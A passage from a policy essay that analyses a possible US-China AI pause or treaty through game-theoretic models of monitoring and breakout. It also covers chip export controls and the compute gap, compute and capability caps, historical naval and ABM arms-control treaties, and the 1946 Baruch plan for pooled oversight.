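Negotiators could partly separate them. Gan assumes each country would have the same share of control under the agreement as it would in a race. Suppose the leader would have 55% of control in a race, but the treaty divides control equally. The follower then has more to lose by cheating, and the critical window falls from 8.94 to about 7.0 months. The agreement would last until about month 18, a gain of more than seven months. The leader's gain from cooperation would fall to 1.38, still enough for it to sign. This resembles the earlier transfer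 under Grieco's formula, except that here the leader concedes something to the follower to make the follower's promise more reliable.

Concern for relative gains has a stronger effect. Gan's payoffs already include the value of strategic control, but each government still ignores how well the other does. Snidal's *r* is the weight each side gives to its rival's payoff. When *r* is 0.1, the critical window rises to 9.1 months and the agreement lasts about ten months. When *r* is 0.2, the critical window is more than 11.5 months and the agreement lasts less than two months. Above about 0.22, no agreement can start. This concern makes the threat to restart more believable, because waiting behind a rival becomes worse. But it also makes cheating more tempting, because it lowers the value of cooperation much more than the value of a successful breakout. At an *r* of 0.1, the value of cooperation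 falls from 2.5 to 2.25, while the value of a successful breakout falls only from 3.2 to 3.14.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents the payoffs as illustrations, and the dates are very sensitive to them. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the scenario that supplies the catch-up times assumes 80%. At 80%, restarting would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2, so a country that discovered cheating would rather wait than join the race, and its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, so with the scenario's own risks the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement holds only from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat would be credible from the start, but a pause would gain so little that the agreement would end almost immediately. Even at half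 the monitoring cost, it would last only until month 5.3.

The game also treats the follower as having won once it passes the leader's frozen models, but Gan's own simulation casts doubt on this. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower moves ahead, but the leader restarts with far more compute and still builds expert-level AI first, in month 39.6. Being overtaken then matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps to disable the leader's data centres. If the winner is whoever builds expert-level AI first, a breakout by the follower would fail, and the leader could accept a pause much longer than 19 months.

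A breakout by the leader could end the agreement sooner. In the main example, China always has 12 months to respond to American cheating, even though American compute is growing too. If the leader needed 12 months' worth of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, China's time to respond would shrink faster than America's as American compute grew, and the agreement would end in month 12.4. If the leader needed the full 18 months' worth, the agreement would still end in month 18.9.

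Deterrence in this model depends heavily on the rival weighing its payoffs rationally. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout still succeeds 68% of the time, but a government with the assumed payoffs wouldn't find it worth attempting. A president who doubted that Beijing calculates this way would want a lower success rate. But even if both countries spent their entire gain from the agreement on monitoring, a breakout on the first day would succeed 51% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require monitoring to cost less than a third of what the model assumes.

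Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes, but not the harm from what inspectors might reveal to a rival. If that harm reduced the leader's payoff by 0.3, a fifth of its gain from cooperation, the critical window would rise to 8.6 months and the agreement would last a year. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. In practice, a false alarm could restart the race, and more intensive monitoring might produce more false alarms.

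In Gan's model, the follower cheats with its whole normal research programme, which would be hard to hide. A smaller secret project with a tenth of the compute and the same diffusion would take almost 20 months to catch up instead of 12, according to the simple formula. The Plan A team estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, according to a discussion of *additional research for plan a*.

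Small projects are also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They argue that as the compute needed for a violation falls, searching for hidden sites becomes unworkable before other kinds of enforcement do. If training methods improved during the pause, the cost of monitoring would therefore probably rise, but Gan holds it constant. A 50% higher cost would end the agreement before the sixth month. Tracking every new chip from the factory would limit the problem, because inspectors would need to search only for chips hidden before the treaty began.

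## Export controls and the compute gap

The United States already tracks many advanced chips after they leave the factory, because its export controls limit who may buy and use them. The leader can use such controls to deny compute to a rival, to enforce an agreement with the follower by keeping compute from countries outside it, or to offer a concession by loosening them in return for something it wants.

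A leader readily accepts denial, because it can hurt the follower far more than the leader. The leader should also have few objections to enforcement, in which the leader and the follower restrict the same outsiders. For example, after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union both joined a group of suppliers that restricted nuclear exports to other countries, even though they were still competing in missiles. Relative gains matter most for concession, because unlike denial and enforcement, it narrows the lead.

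### How large is the gap?

The compute gap appears very large, but published figures measure different things. Anthropic's May essay cited an analysis of product plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cited a study estimating that the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. The Huawei figure compares only two companies, so it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and whatever Chinese laboratories import, smuggle or rent. The elevenfold advantage and the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for are both forecasts of what stricter policy could achieve.

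Other analysts give more weight to how fast China is replacing American chips. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Foreign suppliers' share would fall from 34% to 21% in a year. Kyle Chan told the newspaper that China has made real progress on its own supply chain since the first broad American controls in 2022, and that this has made Beijing more confident.

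Both accounts of 2026 can be right, since Chinese companies can dominate a market that is short of chips. Reuters' *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks* reported in May that Chinese chip factories were struggling to raise output and that many Chinese AI services had rationed access. The two accounts differ mainly about the next few years. Anthropic expects the gap to widen because China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chan's view implies that the controls become less effective each year.

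### Why the models are closer than the chips

If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, an elevenfold advantage equals about three and a half doublings, or 21 months. Chinese models are six to nine months behind, but they would be about 21 months behind if capability depended on compute alone.

One reason is that Chinese laboratories use American chips, which no count of Chinese chip output includes. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. This second route was open until November 2026, because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January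 to close it, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

Diffusion also makes up for a shortage of chips. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with an eleventh of the leader's compute would do its own research at 30% of the leader's speed. It could match the leader's speed if diffusion supplied the other 70%.

A laboratory with few chips can also choose how to divide them between training models and serving customers. If it reserves most of them for training and makes customers wait, its best model may come close to the American frontier while it serves far fewer people. The compute gap would then be most visible in sales and in how widely each country uses AI, which also matter for economic and military strength.

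Anthropic expects compute to matter more. Laboratories need chips to test new methods, and as AI systems do more of the research themselves, a laboratory with more chips can in effect employ more researchers. This is plausible, but how much the capability gap grows also depends on what explains China's success. If rented and smuggled chips explain most of it, better enforcement should widen the gap fairly soon. If copying explains most of it, chip controls will do less, although Anthropic points out that distillation also needs a minimum amount of compute.

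### Chips or secrecy

Gan compares three ways of slowing a follower that starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Two represent chip controls, and the third represents better protection of the leader's methods. In the table below, the middle column gives Gan's results. The last column gives the simple catch-up formula's results for a follower that starts cheating two years into a mutual pause, by which time compute has grown.

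| Change to the follower | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Catch-up time after two years (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 5.1 |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Speed of its own research cut by 25% | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 6.0 |

Secrecy appears to gain the leader the most time at the start. If the leader used all of that time for a longer pause and more safety research, halving diffusion would lower the risk of catastrophe in Gan's scenario from 29% to 18%, and either of the chip measures would lower it to 24%.

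However, the comparison is uneven because it compares a 50% cut with a 25% cut. When Gan makes equal small cuts, the advantage disappears. Reducing either diffusion or the follower's own research by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time, and by the simple formula, halving either one raises it to a little over 16 months.

Cutting the follower's research speed may not be as hard as cutting diffusion by the same percentage, and Gan doesn't model the difficulty of either. Because research speed depends on the square root of compute, slowing the follower's research by 25% requires removing 44% of its compute, and slowing it by half requires removing three quarters. Nobody knows what it would take to halve diffusion, which includes published papers and engineers who change jobs as well as distillation and theft.

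Chip controls do better in the last column because growing compute speeds up the follower's own research but not diffusion. A leader planning a pause of a few months should therefore put security first, while one planning a pause of several years needs to control chips as well. Secrecy also makes inspection harder because it hides information that inspectors may need to see. Chip controls avoid this problem and give the leader something to trade.

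### A concession that China did not want

The history of Nvidia's H200 chip shows how difficult that trade can be. President Trump's second administration kept most of the controls it inherited and at first tightened them by banning exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. But in December 2025 the administration approved sales of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but not Nvidia's best chip. A rule in January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to security conditions.

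Companies with Chinese ties had sought more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips, and by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, according to a congressional report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. At the per-chip rate used earlier, that many chips working together could in principle repeat GPT-5's estimated training in a little over two days. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

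Few of the H200 chips arrived. In mid-May, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them but that Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said, in remarks recorded by Fudan University, that China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to". Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China.

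By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" and said American policy had not changed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only older chips and would accept not selling it any. But he added that China would then make its own chips, according to NPR.

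Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government let them have. Reuters reported that Chinese policymakers see dependence on American chips as a supply-chain weakness, and the H20 ban gave them reason to. In the earlier example, Beijing would accept a safety commitment that left it worse off by 4 in exchange for chips worth 6. Suppose that a later cut-off would leave China worse off by 2, because its companies had put off switching to Chinese chips. If Beijing sees a 25% chance of a cut-off, the offer is worth 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 2, or 4, so Beijing neither gains nor loses from the bargain. At any higher chance it refuses, so the leader's concession also has a commitment problem.

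### Off the table in September

Washington did not offer chips in exchange for AI safety at the September summit. Lawder and Slodkowski (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier*, that Bessent had proposed that the two countries notify each other about AI safety problems. Four days later, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the trade negotiations did not cover the best American chips. Reuters' *Details on our trade talks with China to come Monday* (2026) quotes him calling them "the crown jewels of American technology" and the way the United States stays ahead. Greer was describing the trade talks, but neither government's account of the summit linked chip controls to AI safety either.

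The administration has sometimes held back enforcement to preserve goodwill with China. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, came under investigation in 2024 on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department delayed declaring it a security threat. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Trump defended the delay by saying faster action could have caused "a blow-up with China". Such a concession is hard to use in a treaty because Washington did not announce it and Beijing promised nothing in return.

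The November rule on rented computing power closed much of the remote-access route. It requires a licence once a data centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the same rate as before, 750 chips would take more than five months to repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking and about seven years to repeat GPT-5's. The limit therefore allows small projects but not competitive ones. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data centre's use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the full effect may not appear until 2027.

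Washington can end a rental, unlike a chip sale, so the new rule could support a bargain in which each licence depended on Chinese compliance. But the risk of termination makes rental less attractive to Beijing, which already worries about being cut off.

### Do controls help or hurt an agreement?

Supporters of controls can argue that holding compute back lengthens the response window, giving inspectors more time. By the simple formula, doubling the follower's research compute would shorten its catch-up time at the start of a pause from 12 months to about 10. Controls also give Washington something to offer, since Chinese companies want the chips even if their government is wary of them.

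Critics answer that controls damage the trust an agreement needs. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that after the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that Beijing needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". That need gives Beijing a reason to talk, but its goal would be relief from controls, and it might treat a safety agreement only as a way to get that relief.

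Controls also encourage China to find substitutes. Anthropic sees little evidence that they have sped up the Chinese chip industry, and rightly notes that Beijing began its large subsidies years earlier. But that doesn't explain why Beijing turned down most of the H200s its companies wanted, which makes more sense if Beijing had learned from earlier bans not to rely on American supply. If substitution is succeeding, as Chan believes, Washington should trade its controls early. Bessent thinks China is "many years behind" in chips, which would be a reason to wait.

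The most serious political problem with export controls is that they would make Beijing suspicious of any freeze Washington proposed. Because the United States is already cutting off China's supply of chips, a freeze would look like a way to make China's disadvantage permanent. Washington could respond by relaxing some controls when a freeze began, but that would narrow its lead. A leading country that wants both the largest possible compute gap and an agreement will eventually have to choose between them.

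### China's own controls

On 16 October, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports. It would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The 23 that concern AI include chip designs, computing clusters and language models. The draft would restrict exports of a model's weights and source code if the model was trained on data that Beijing considers important to national security or the economy, and either has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reported. Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt, and other open-source exports could get automatic licences. Companies had to start registering exports immediately, before the rules were final.

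The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk is less generous, saying that in recent years Beijing has used the list for technologies that give it leverage because other countries depend on them, such as rare-earth processing. *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (The National, 2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, of the non-profit Asia Institute, expected American retaliation and thought the proposal showed how fragile the trade truce was.

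If Beijing offered to relax these controls, Washington would gain less than Chinese laboratories would from access to American chips, because the United States is ahead and has less need of Chinese models. The controls could be more useful for enforcing an agreement. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest models that anyone can download, and a third country could use one to start its own programme. An agreement that covered only chips would not prevent this, and the exemptions for open-source models suggest that Beijing does not yet intend to prevent it either. The United States has moved the other way, and its November rule formally removed an unenforced control on exports of model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

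### Keeping the suppliers together

Neither denial nor enforcement works if other suppliers sell the restricted goods. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) faced this problem from 1950 to 1994. Its members, which included Japan and most of NATO, agreed on goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc or China. CoCom had no treaty, and every decision had to be unanimous. Western European countries depended more than the United States on trade with the east, so the same ban cost them more.

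The United States held the group together with payment, pressure and compromise. European members received American aid, which a 1951 law threatened to end for countries that sold banned goods, though presidents usually granted waivers. The members shortened their lists of banned goods in 1954 and allowed exceptions for particular sales. At first they restricted sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the stricter rules in 1957 and others followed. In the 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment that could help make quieter submarine propellers. Congress imposed sanctions on both companies, and Japan tightened its export controls.

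Suppose that joint export controls bring the United States a benefit of 40 at a cost of 10, while an ally gets a benefit of 6 at the same cost. The ally loses 4 by taking part, but the United States gains 30, so it could cover the ally's loss and still be 26 ahead. If the ally is the only other supplier and the United States refuses to compensate it, the controls may fail altogether.

The same imbalance exists in AI. The Netherlands gives up sales of lithography machines, and Malaysia and Singapore stand to lose data centre business, while the lead this protects belongs mainly to American companies. The November rule relies more on threats than on payment. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

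CoCom also had an advantage that an AI agreement might lack, because the Soviet Union could not supply most of the technology that members withheld. China can already supply AI chips and models, though its chips are scarce, so Washington would need Beijing to join the controls to enforce limits on third countries. Beijing would have little reason to join while it remained the main target of the controls.

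## Freezes, ratios and equal caps

Beijing might agree to joint controls on other countries if a treaty limited American compute as well as Chinese. The two governments would then have to decide how much each could keep. Even if both wanted a treaty, they could fail to sign one because they disagreed about its terms.

### The bargain comes first

In Fearon's model of cooperation, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then enforce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer either deal to none, but they have different favourites, so each may wait for the other to give in. While they wait, neither gets the benefits of a deal.

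Suppose an AI treaty would bring benefits worth 1 a year in total. One version gives the leader 0.6 and the follower 0.4, and the other reverses the shares. If they do not settle at once, their average wait in years is

*T* = *b* / [*i*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *b*)]

Here *b* is how much more each side gets from its favourite version (0.2), *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each loses per year without a treaty, and *i* is the rate at which they discount the future. If each loses 0.1 a year and *i* is 10%, the average wait is two years. At 5% it is four years, because a better share is worth more to governments that care about the distant future. If each loses 0.6 a year instead of 0.1, the average wait at the 10% rate falls to one year. These averages apply when both sides hold out. One side may also give way immediately, and an offer to split the difference can shorten the wait.

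The side that loses less without a deal can hold out longer and tends to get better terms. In 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. A president who expects chip controls to weaken China could reason the same way. Dulles's policy required a long wait, since the Soviet Union lasted another 36 years.

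Terms that favour one side are also harder to enforce. Suppose each side could gain 3 a year by cheating until the other responded, and would lose 0.1 a year once cooperation had ended. At a discount rate of 10%, both sides keep to an evenly split deal if they can detect and respond to cheating within about 26 months. A side that receives a fifth of the benefits keeps to the deal only if the other can detect and respond within about 12 months. A lopsided AI treaty would therefore need faster inspections than a balanced one.

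Fearon adds that governments have little reason to bargain seriously over limits they do not expect to be able to monitor. They may sign something vague for political purposes instead. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November 2026 fit this description, though they would also be consistent with a leader that simply did not want limits.

### Dividing 110 units of compute

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. The table compares three simple rules.

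| Rule | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 90 |
| Halve both | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 | 45 |
| Equal cap of 50, on the first day | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 | 40 |
| Equal cap of 50, once the follower has grown | 50 | 50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

The leader would usually like a freeze best, because a freeze lets it keep all its chips and its whole advantage. But each side will compare a freeze with what it expects to happen without one. A leader that expects to pull further ahead and a follower that expects to catch up may both think they would give up too much by agreeing to a freeze.

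Halving would force the leader to switch off 50 units and the follower only 5. In return, development would slow. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, both would work at about 71% of their former speed, and the follower would still work at 32% of the leader's speed. A leader that worries mainly about the danger of AI might therefore prefer halving to a freeze.

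The follower has a reason to resist halving even though it preserves the ratio. If training a competitive model takes 8 units, the follower could train one under a freeze. Halving would leave it with 5 units, too few to train one, while the leader could still train six at once. But if the project the follower fears most takes 60 units, halving would leave the leader unable to carry it out, and the follower might welcome the cut.

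An equal cap suits the follower best. The leader would lose half its compute immediately, while the follower could grow fivefold. If the follower's compute doubled every six months, it would reach the 50-unit cap in about 14 months. If export controls slowed this to one doubling a year, it would take about 28 months. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on the cap and the export controls together. A cap of 100 units would not reduce the leader's compute at first, but the follower would catch up in about 20 months if its compute doubled every six months.

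A cap on capability instead limits how well a model may perform on agreed tests, however much compute its developer used. If the two governments set the cap at the level of today's best American model, China could close the capability gap. The United States would still have ten times as much compute, so it could run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model and resume the race faster if the treaty collapsed. Washington might accept this more readily than an equal cap on compute, which would remove its compute lead, the larger of its two advantages.

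Capability caps also stay effective longer than compute caps. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, 50 units would do as much after two years as 200 do today, so a compute cap would have to tighten to have the same effect. But compute caps are easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips. To enforce a capability cap, they would have to find every strong model and make sure it was not underperforming on their tests.

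### Five, five and three

The main precedent for limits by ratio is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, the United States had the most money to build a larger one, and Japan was trying to keep up with both. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3 (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). France and Italy could each have 175,000 tons. With a few exceptions, the members could not start building new capital ships for ten years. Capital ships were hard to hide, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

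The ratio depended on what the negotiators counted. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the Japanese delegation at first put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147, 100 and 70.5. On that basis, a freeze would have kept Britain well ahead. Britain instead accepted an equal cap with the United States because it feared it would finish third if the race continued. The treaty also let Britain build as many cruisers as it liked, and cruisers protected its empire's long sea routes. Britain gave up its lead gradually, starting with 580,450 tons against 500,650 for the United States and moving to equality as the two countries replaced old ships.

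The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but President Warren Harding could not count on Congress to pay for it. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Senator William Borah led a popular campaign for cuts and pushed Harding into calling a conference. A treaty would give Harding equality with Britain without the expense. If the talks failed, he could blame the other governments and ask Congress to fund a race. The other governments had good reason to avoid a race because Britain's economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921 and the navy was taking almost a third of Japan's national budget.

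Japan wanted a fleet with 70% of the American tonnage. Planners in both navies thought Japan needed about that much to win a battle in the western Pacific, which is why the Americans insisted on 60%. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, American codebreakers had read Japanese cables and confirmed what Tokyo would need to accept the lower figure. In Fearon's model, each side learns the other's limit by waiting to see who gives in, but Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes could skip much of that wait because of the codebreakers' work.

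In return for accepting 60%, Japan got a ban on new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. An American fleet would have to fight far from its repair docks, so Japan could dominate its own region with fewer ships. Hughes expected to lose little by agreeing, since he believed Congress would never pay for large bases there in peacetime.

### Cruisers, and Japan's demand for equality

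The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could build, so countries competed on numbers. Over the next five years, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed, partly because Britain insisted on having more cruisers than anyone else. An AI treaty that capped only large training runs could similarly lead both countries to spend more on better methods or on chips that run finished models.

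A compromise reached in London in 1930 allowed Japan almost 70% as much tonnage as the United States in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% as much in heavy cruisers. To make the lower ratio easier for Japan to accept, the United States agreed not to finish its last heavy cruisers until 1938. Japan would therefore have 72.2% as much heavy cruiser tonnage as the United States in 1935, and the ratio would fall afterwards.

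The compromise divided Japan. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi forced it through over the objections of senior admirals, and died after a gunman shot him. The treaty's opponents then drove its supporters out of influential positions in the navy. On 29 December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) expressed regret but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty.

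At the next London conference, Japan proposed a "common upper limit", an equal cap for all three navies. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, told the Senate that this would change the 5-5-3 ratio to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5 (Davis, 1936, *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). He thought either would give Japan superiority, because the United States had more distant territory and longer sea routes to defend. At the conference, he had argued that "equal armaments do not insure equal security" and offered a proportional reduction for everyone instead. For AI, the equivalent would be halving both sides' compute. Japan's delegates walked out on 15 January 1936, and the treaties expired at the end of the year.

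The United States also had less reason to compromise than in 1921. President Franklin Roosevelt had persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred new ships, and governments had come to see military spending as a way to revive their economies.

The ratio had held for almost 15 years, and historians generally agree that it saved money and improved relations. But Davis could defend 5 to 3 on geographic grounds. An American negotiator would find it harder to justify 10 to 1 in compute, which mainly reflects who could buy more chips. Beijing would probably see such a ratio as a demand that China stay inferior, as Japan's admirals saw the naval ratio.

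### Signing to gain an advantage

Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that states pursue arms control for three purposes. Some officials want to reduce armaments in general. Others want stability, which means limiting the weapons that make striking first attractive. A third group wants an advantage over a rival.

A government that seeks an advantage still needs a partner willing to sign. The partner may sign because it misjudges the terms or because its leader needs a success at home. The two sides may also gain in different areas, as the United States did in ships and Japan in bases, or each may expect the agreement to favour it over time.

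Maurer's main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought that American electronics would eventually produce much better defences than the Soviet Union could build. In 1969 Laird proposed a system with a dozen sites. The Senate approved the first phase, with two sites, only by the vice president's casting vote.

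Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the other ten sites. They then supported a strict limit that would hold the Soviet Union to the number Congress would allow. When senators seemed willing to fund four sites, they wanted a treaty that gave the United States four and the Soviet Union one. Later, they sought thousands of interceptors around American missile silos while the Soviet Union kept a single site near Moscow. President Nixon judged that Moscow would never agree, and the treaty allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one.

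The Pentagon still won the right to continue testing and research, and a clause that let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at risk. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001, when its technology was more mature and Russia had refused to amend the treaty. Maurer sees this as the natural result of what Laird and Packard had wanted. Their intentions are well documented, but nobody in 1972 could have planned for 2001, when smaller states' missiles had become a major reason to build defences. Even so, the episode would give Beijing reason to be suspicious if Washington proposed an AI freeze that allowed research and was easy to leave.

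### Where a leader will accept limits

In these cases, American officials accepted limits on what they could not get the money to build. Hughes conceded bases that Congress would not fund, and Laird and Packard changed their position each time Congress seemed to change its mind. Britain accepted equality because it expected to be overtaken. A leading state tends to accept limits where it is weak or racing is costly, and to resist them where it is strong. A few cases cannot establish a general rule. Fear of another war also influenced governments in 1921.

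The United States is strongest in compute, and Congress would find it harder to stop data centres than President Harding's battleships. It could stop the ships by withholding money, but private companies pay for most American data centres, so it would have to pass a law to stop those. The United States is therefore unlikely to accept an equal cap on compute unless investors lose patience, the danger becomes much more obvious, or China seems about to overtake it anyway.

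The condition also suggests which units each side would want to count. Washington could favour a cap on data centres' electricity use, since China is shorter of chips than of electricity. Such a cap would constrain China more than the United States if Chinese chips needed more electricity for the same work. Beijing would rather limit the number of advanced chips.

### Paying the leader to give ground

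China could compensate the United States for accepting a cap that narrowed the American lead. Grieco's formula implies that even a little compensation can make the leading state much more willing to sign. Fearon notes Keohane's argument that such compensation is easier to arrange in an institution that handles several issues at once.

China could pay most of the cost of inspections, but the sum would be small compared with the value of the American lead. Access to the Chinese market could be worth more, particularly to American technology companies that would lose business under a cap and might otherwise lobby against it. A guaranteed supply of rare earths would relieve American shortages, but Beijing could cut it off again, just as Washington could cut off chips it had offered as a concession.

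The timing of compensation therefore matters as much as its size. Suppose the leader puts a value of 12 on the ground it would lose, and the follower offers 15 in three yearly payments of 5. If the leader gives up all the ground in the first year, the follower can stop after one payment, leaving the leader with a loss of 7. If the leader gives ground in three steps worth 4 each, and takes each step only after a payment, it is never worse off than it was at the start. The follower risks losing one payment of 5 if the leader then refuses to give ground.

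Compute limits could tighten in similar stages. In the first year, the leader might stay at 100 units and the follower at 10 while inspectors showed they could do their work. The limits might then move to 80 and 15, and later to 60 and 20, reducing the ratio from 10:1 to 3:1. Washington could halt the process at any review if China had cheated or stopped paying. The 1930 naval compromise shows the risk of schedules that favour one side early and the other later. Japan gave notice of withdrawal just before its share of heavy cruisers was due to peak, although its admirals would probably have pushed to leave anyway.

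A short freeze may be the easiest first stage. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when an agreement will not last long, and Gan's results suggest that a short pause is also easier to police. But Fearon points out that one bargain often sets a precedent for the next, so Beijing might refuse even a one-year freeze for fear that it would make 10 to 1 the normal ratio. Washington could reduce that fear by agreeing at the start on the date when China's limit would first rise.

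## Pooled oversight and who gives up control first

Under staged compute limits, each government could still stop at any review and decide alone what to build next. Pooled oversight would take away some of that freedom, and how much would depend on the degree of pooling. An American laboratory planning a large training run illustrates this.

If the American and Chinese governments only share information, an American laboratory trains its model and Washington tells Beijing about it. The incident channel announced in September is a weak version of this. Under joint inspection, Chinese inspectors can check what the laboratory reports but cannot stop the training. Under a joint veto, the training needs Beijing's consent as well as Washington's. In a joint project, an organisation that belongs to both countries trains the model, and both receive the result. Only a joint veto and a joint project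 are pooled oversight in the strict sense, because sharing information and admitting inspectors leave each government in charge of its own programme.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the two governments disagree. If a large run needs approval from both, China can block the best American project by doing nothing. If a run can go ahead unless both object, the United States has given up almost nothing. A leader that quits a veto arrangement also regains its freedom immediately, whereas if it quit a joint project, the follower would keep the technology.

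### The offer of 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to place the technology under international control. The idea came from a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential member. The two groups doubted that inspectors could reliably tell peaceful national programmes from military ones, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would itself own or manage the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors. Any government that ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no government could gain much by seizing those on its territory.

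President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Baruch added that violators must face "condign punishment", and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. An early stage was a survey of the world's uranium, which would have opened Soviet territory to outsiders.

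Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy every existing bomb within three months, then work out controls. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. On 30 December, 10 of the commission's 12 members approved a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

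### Why neither side would go first

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but each wanted the other to take the dangerous step first. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its mines and factories while the Americans still had the bomb. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building.

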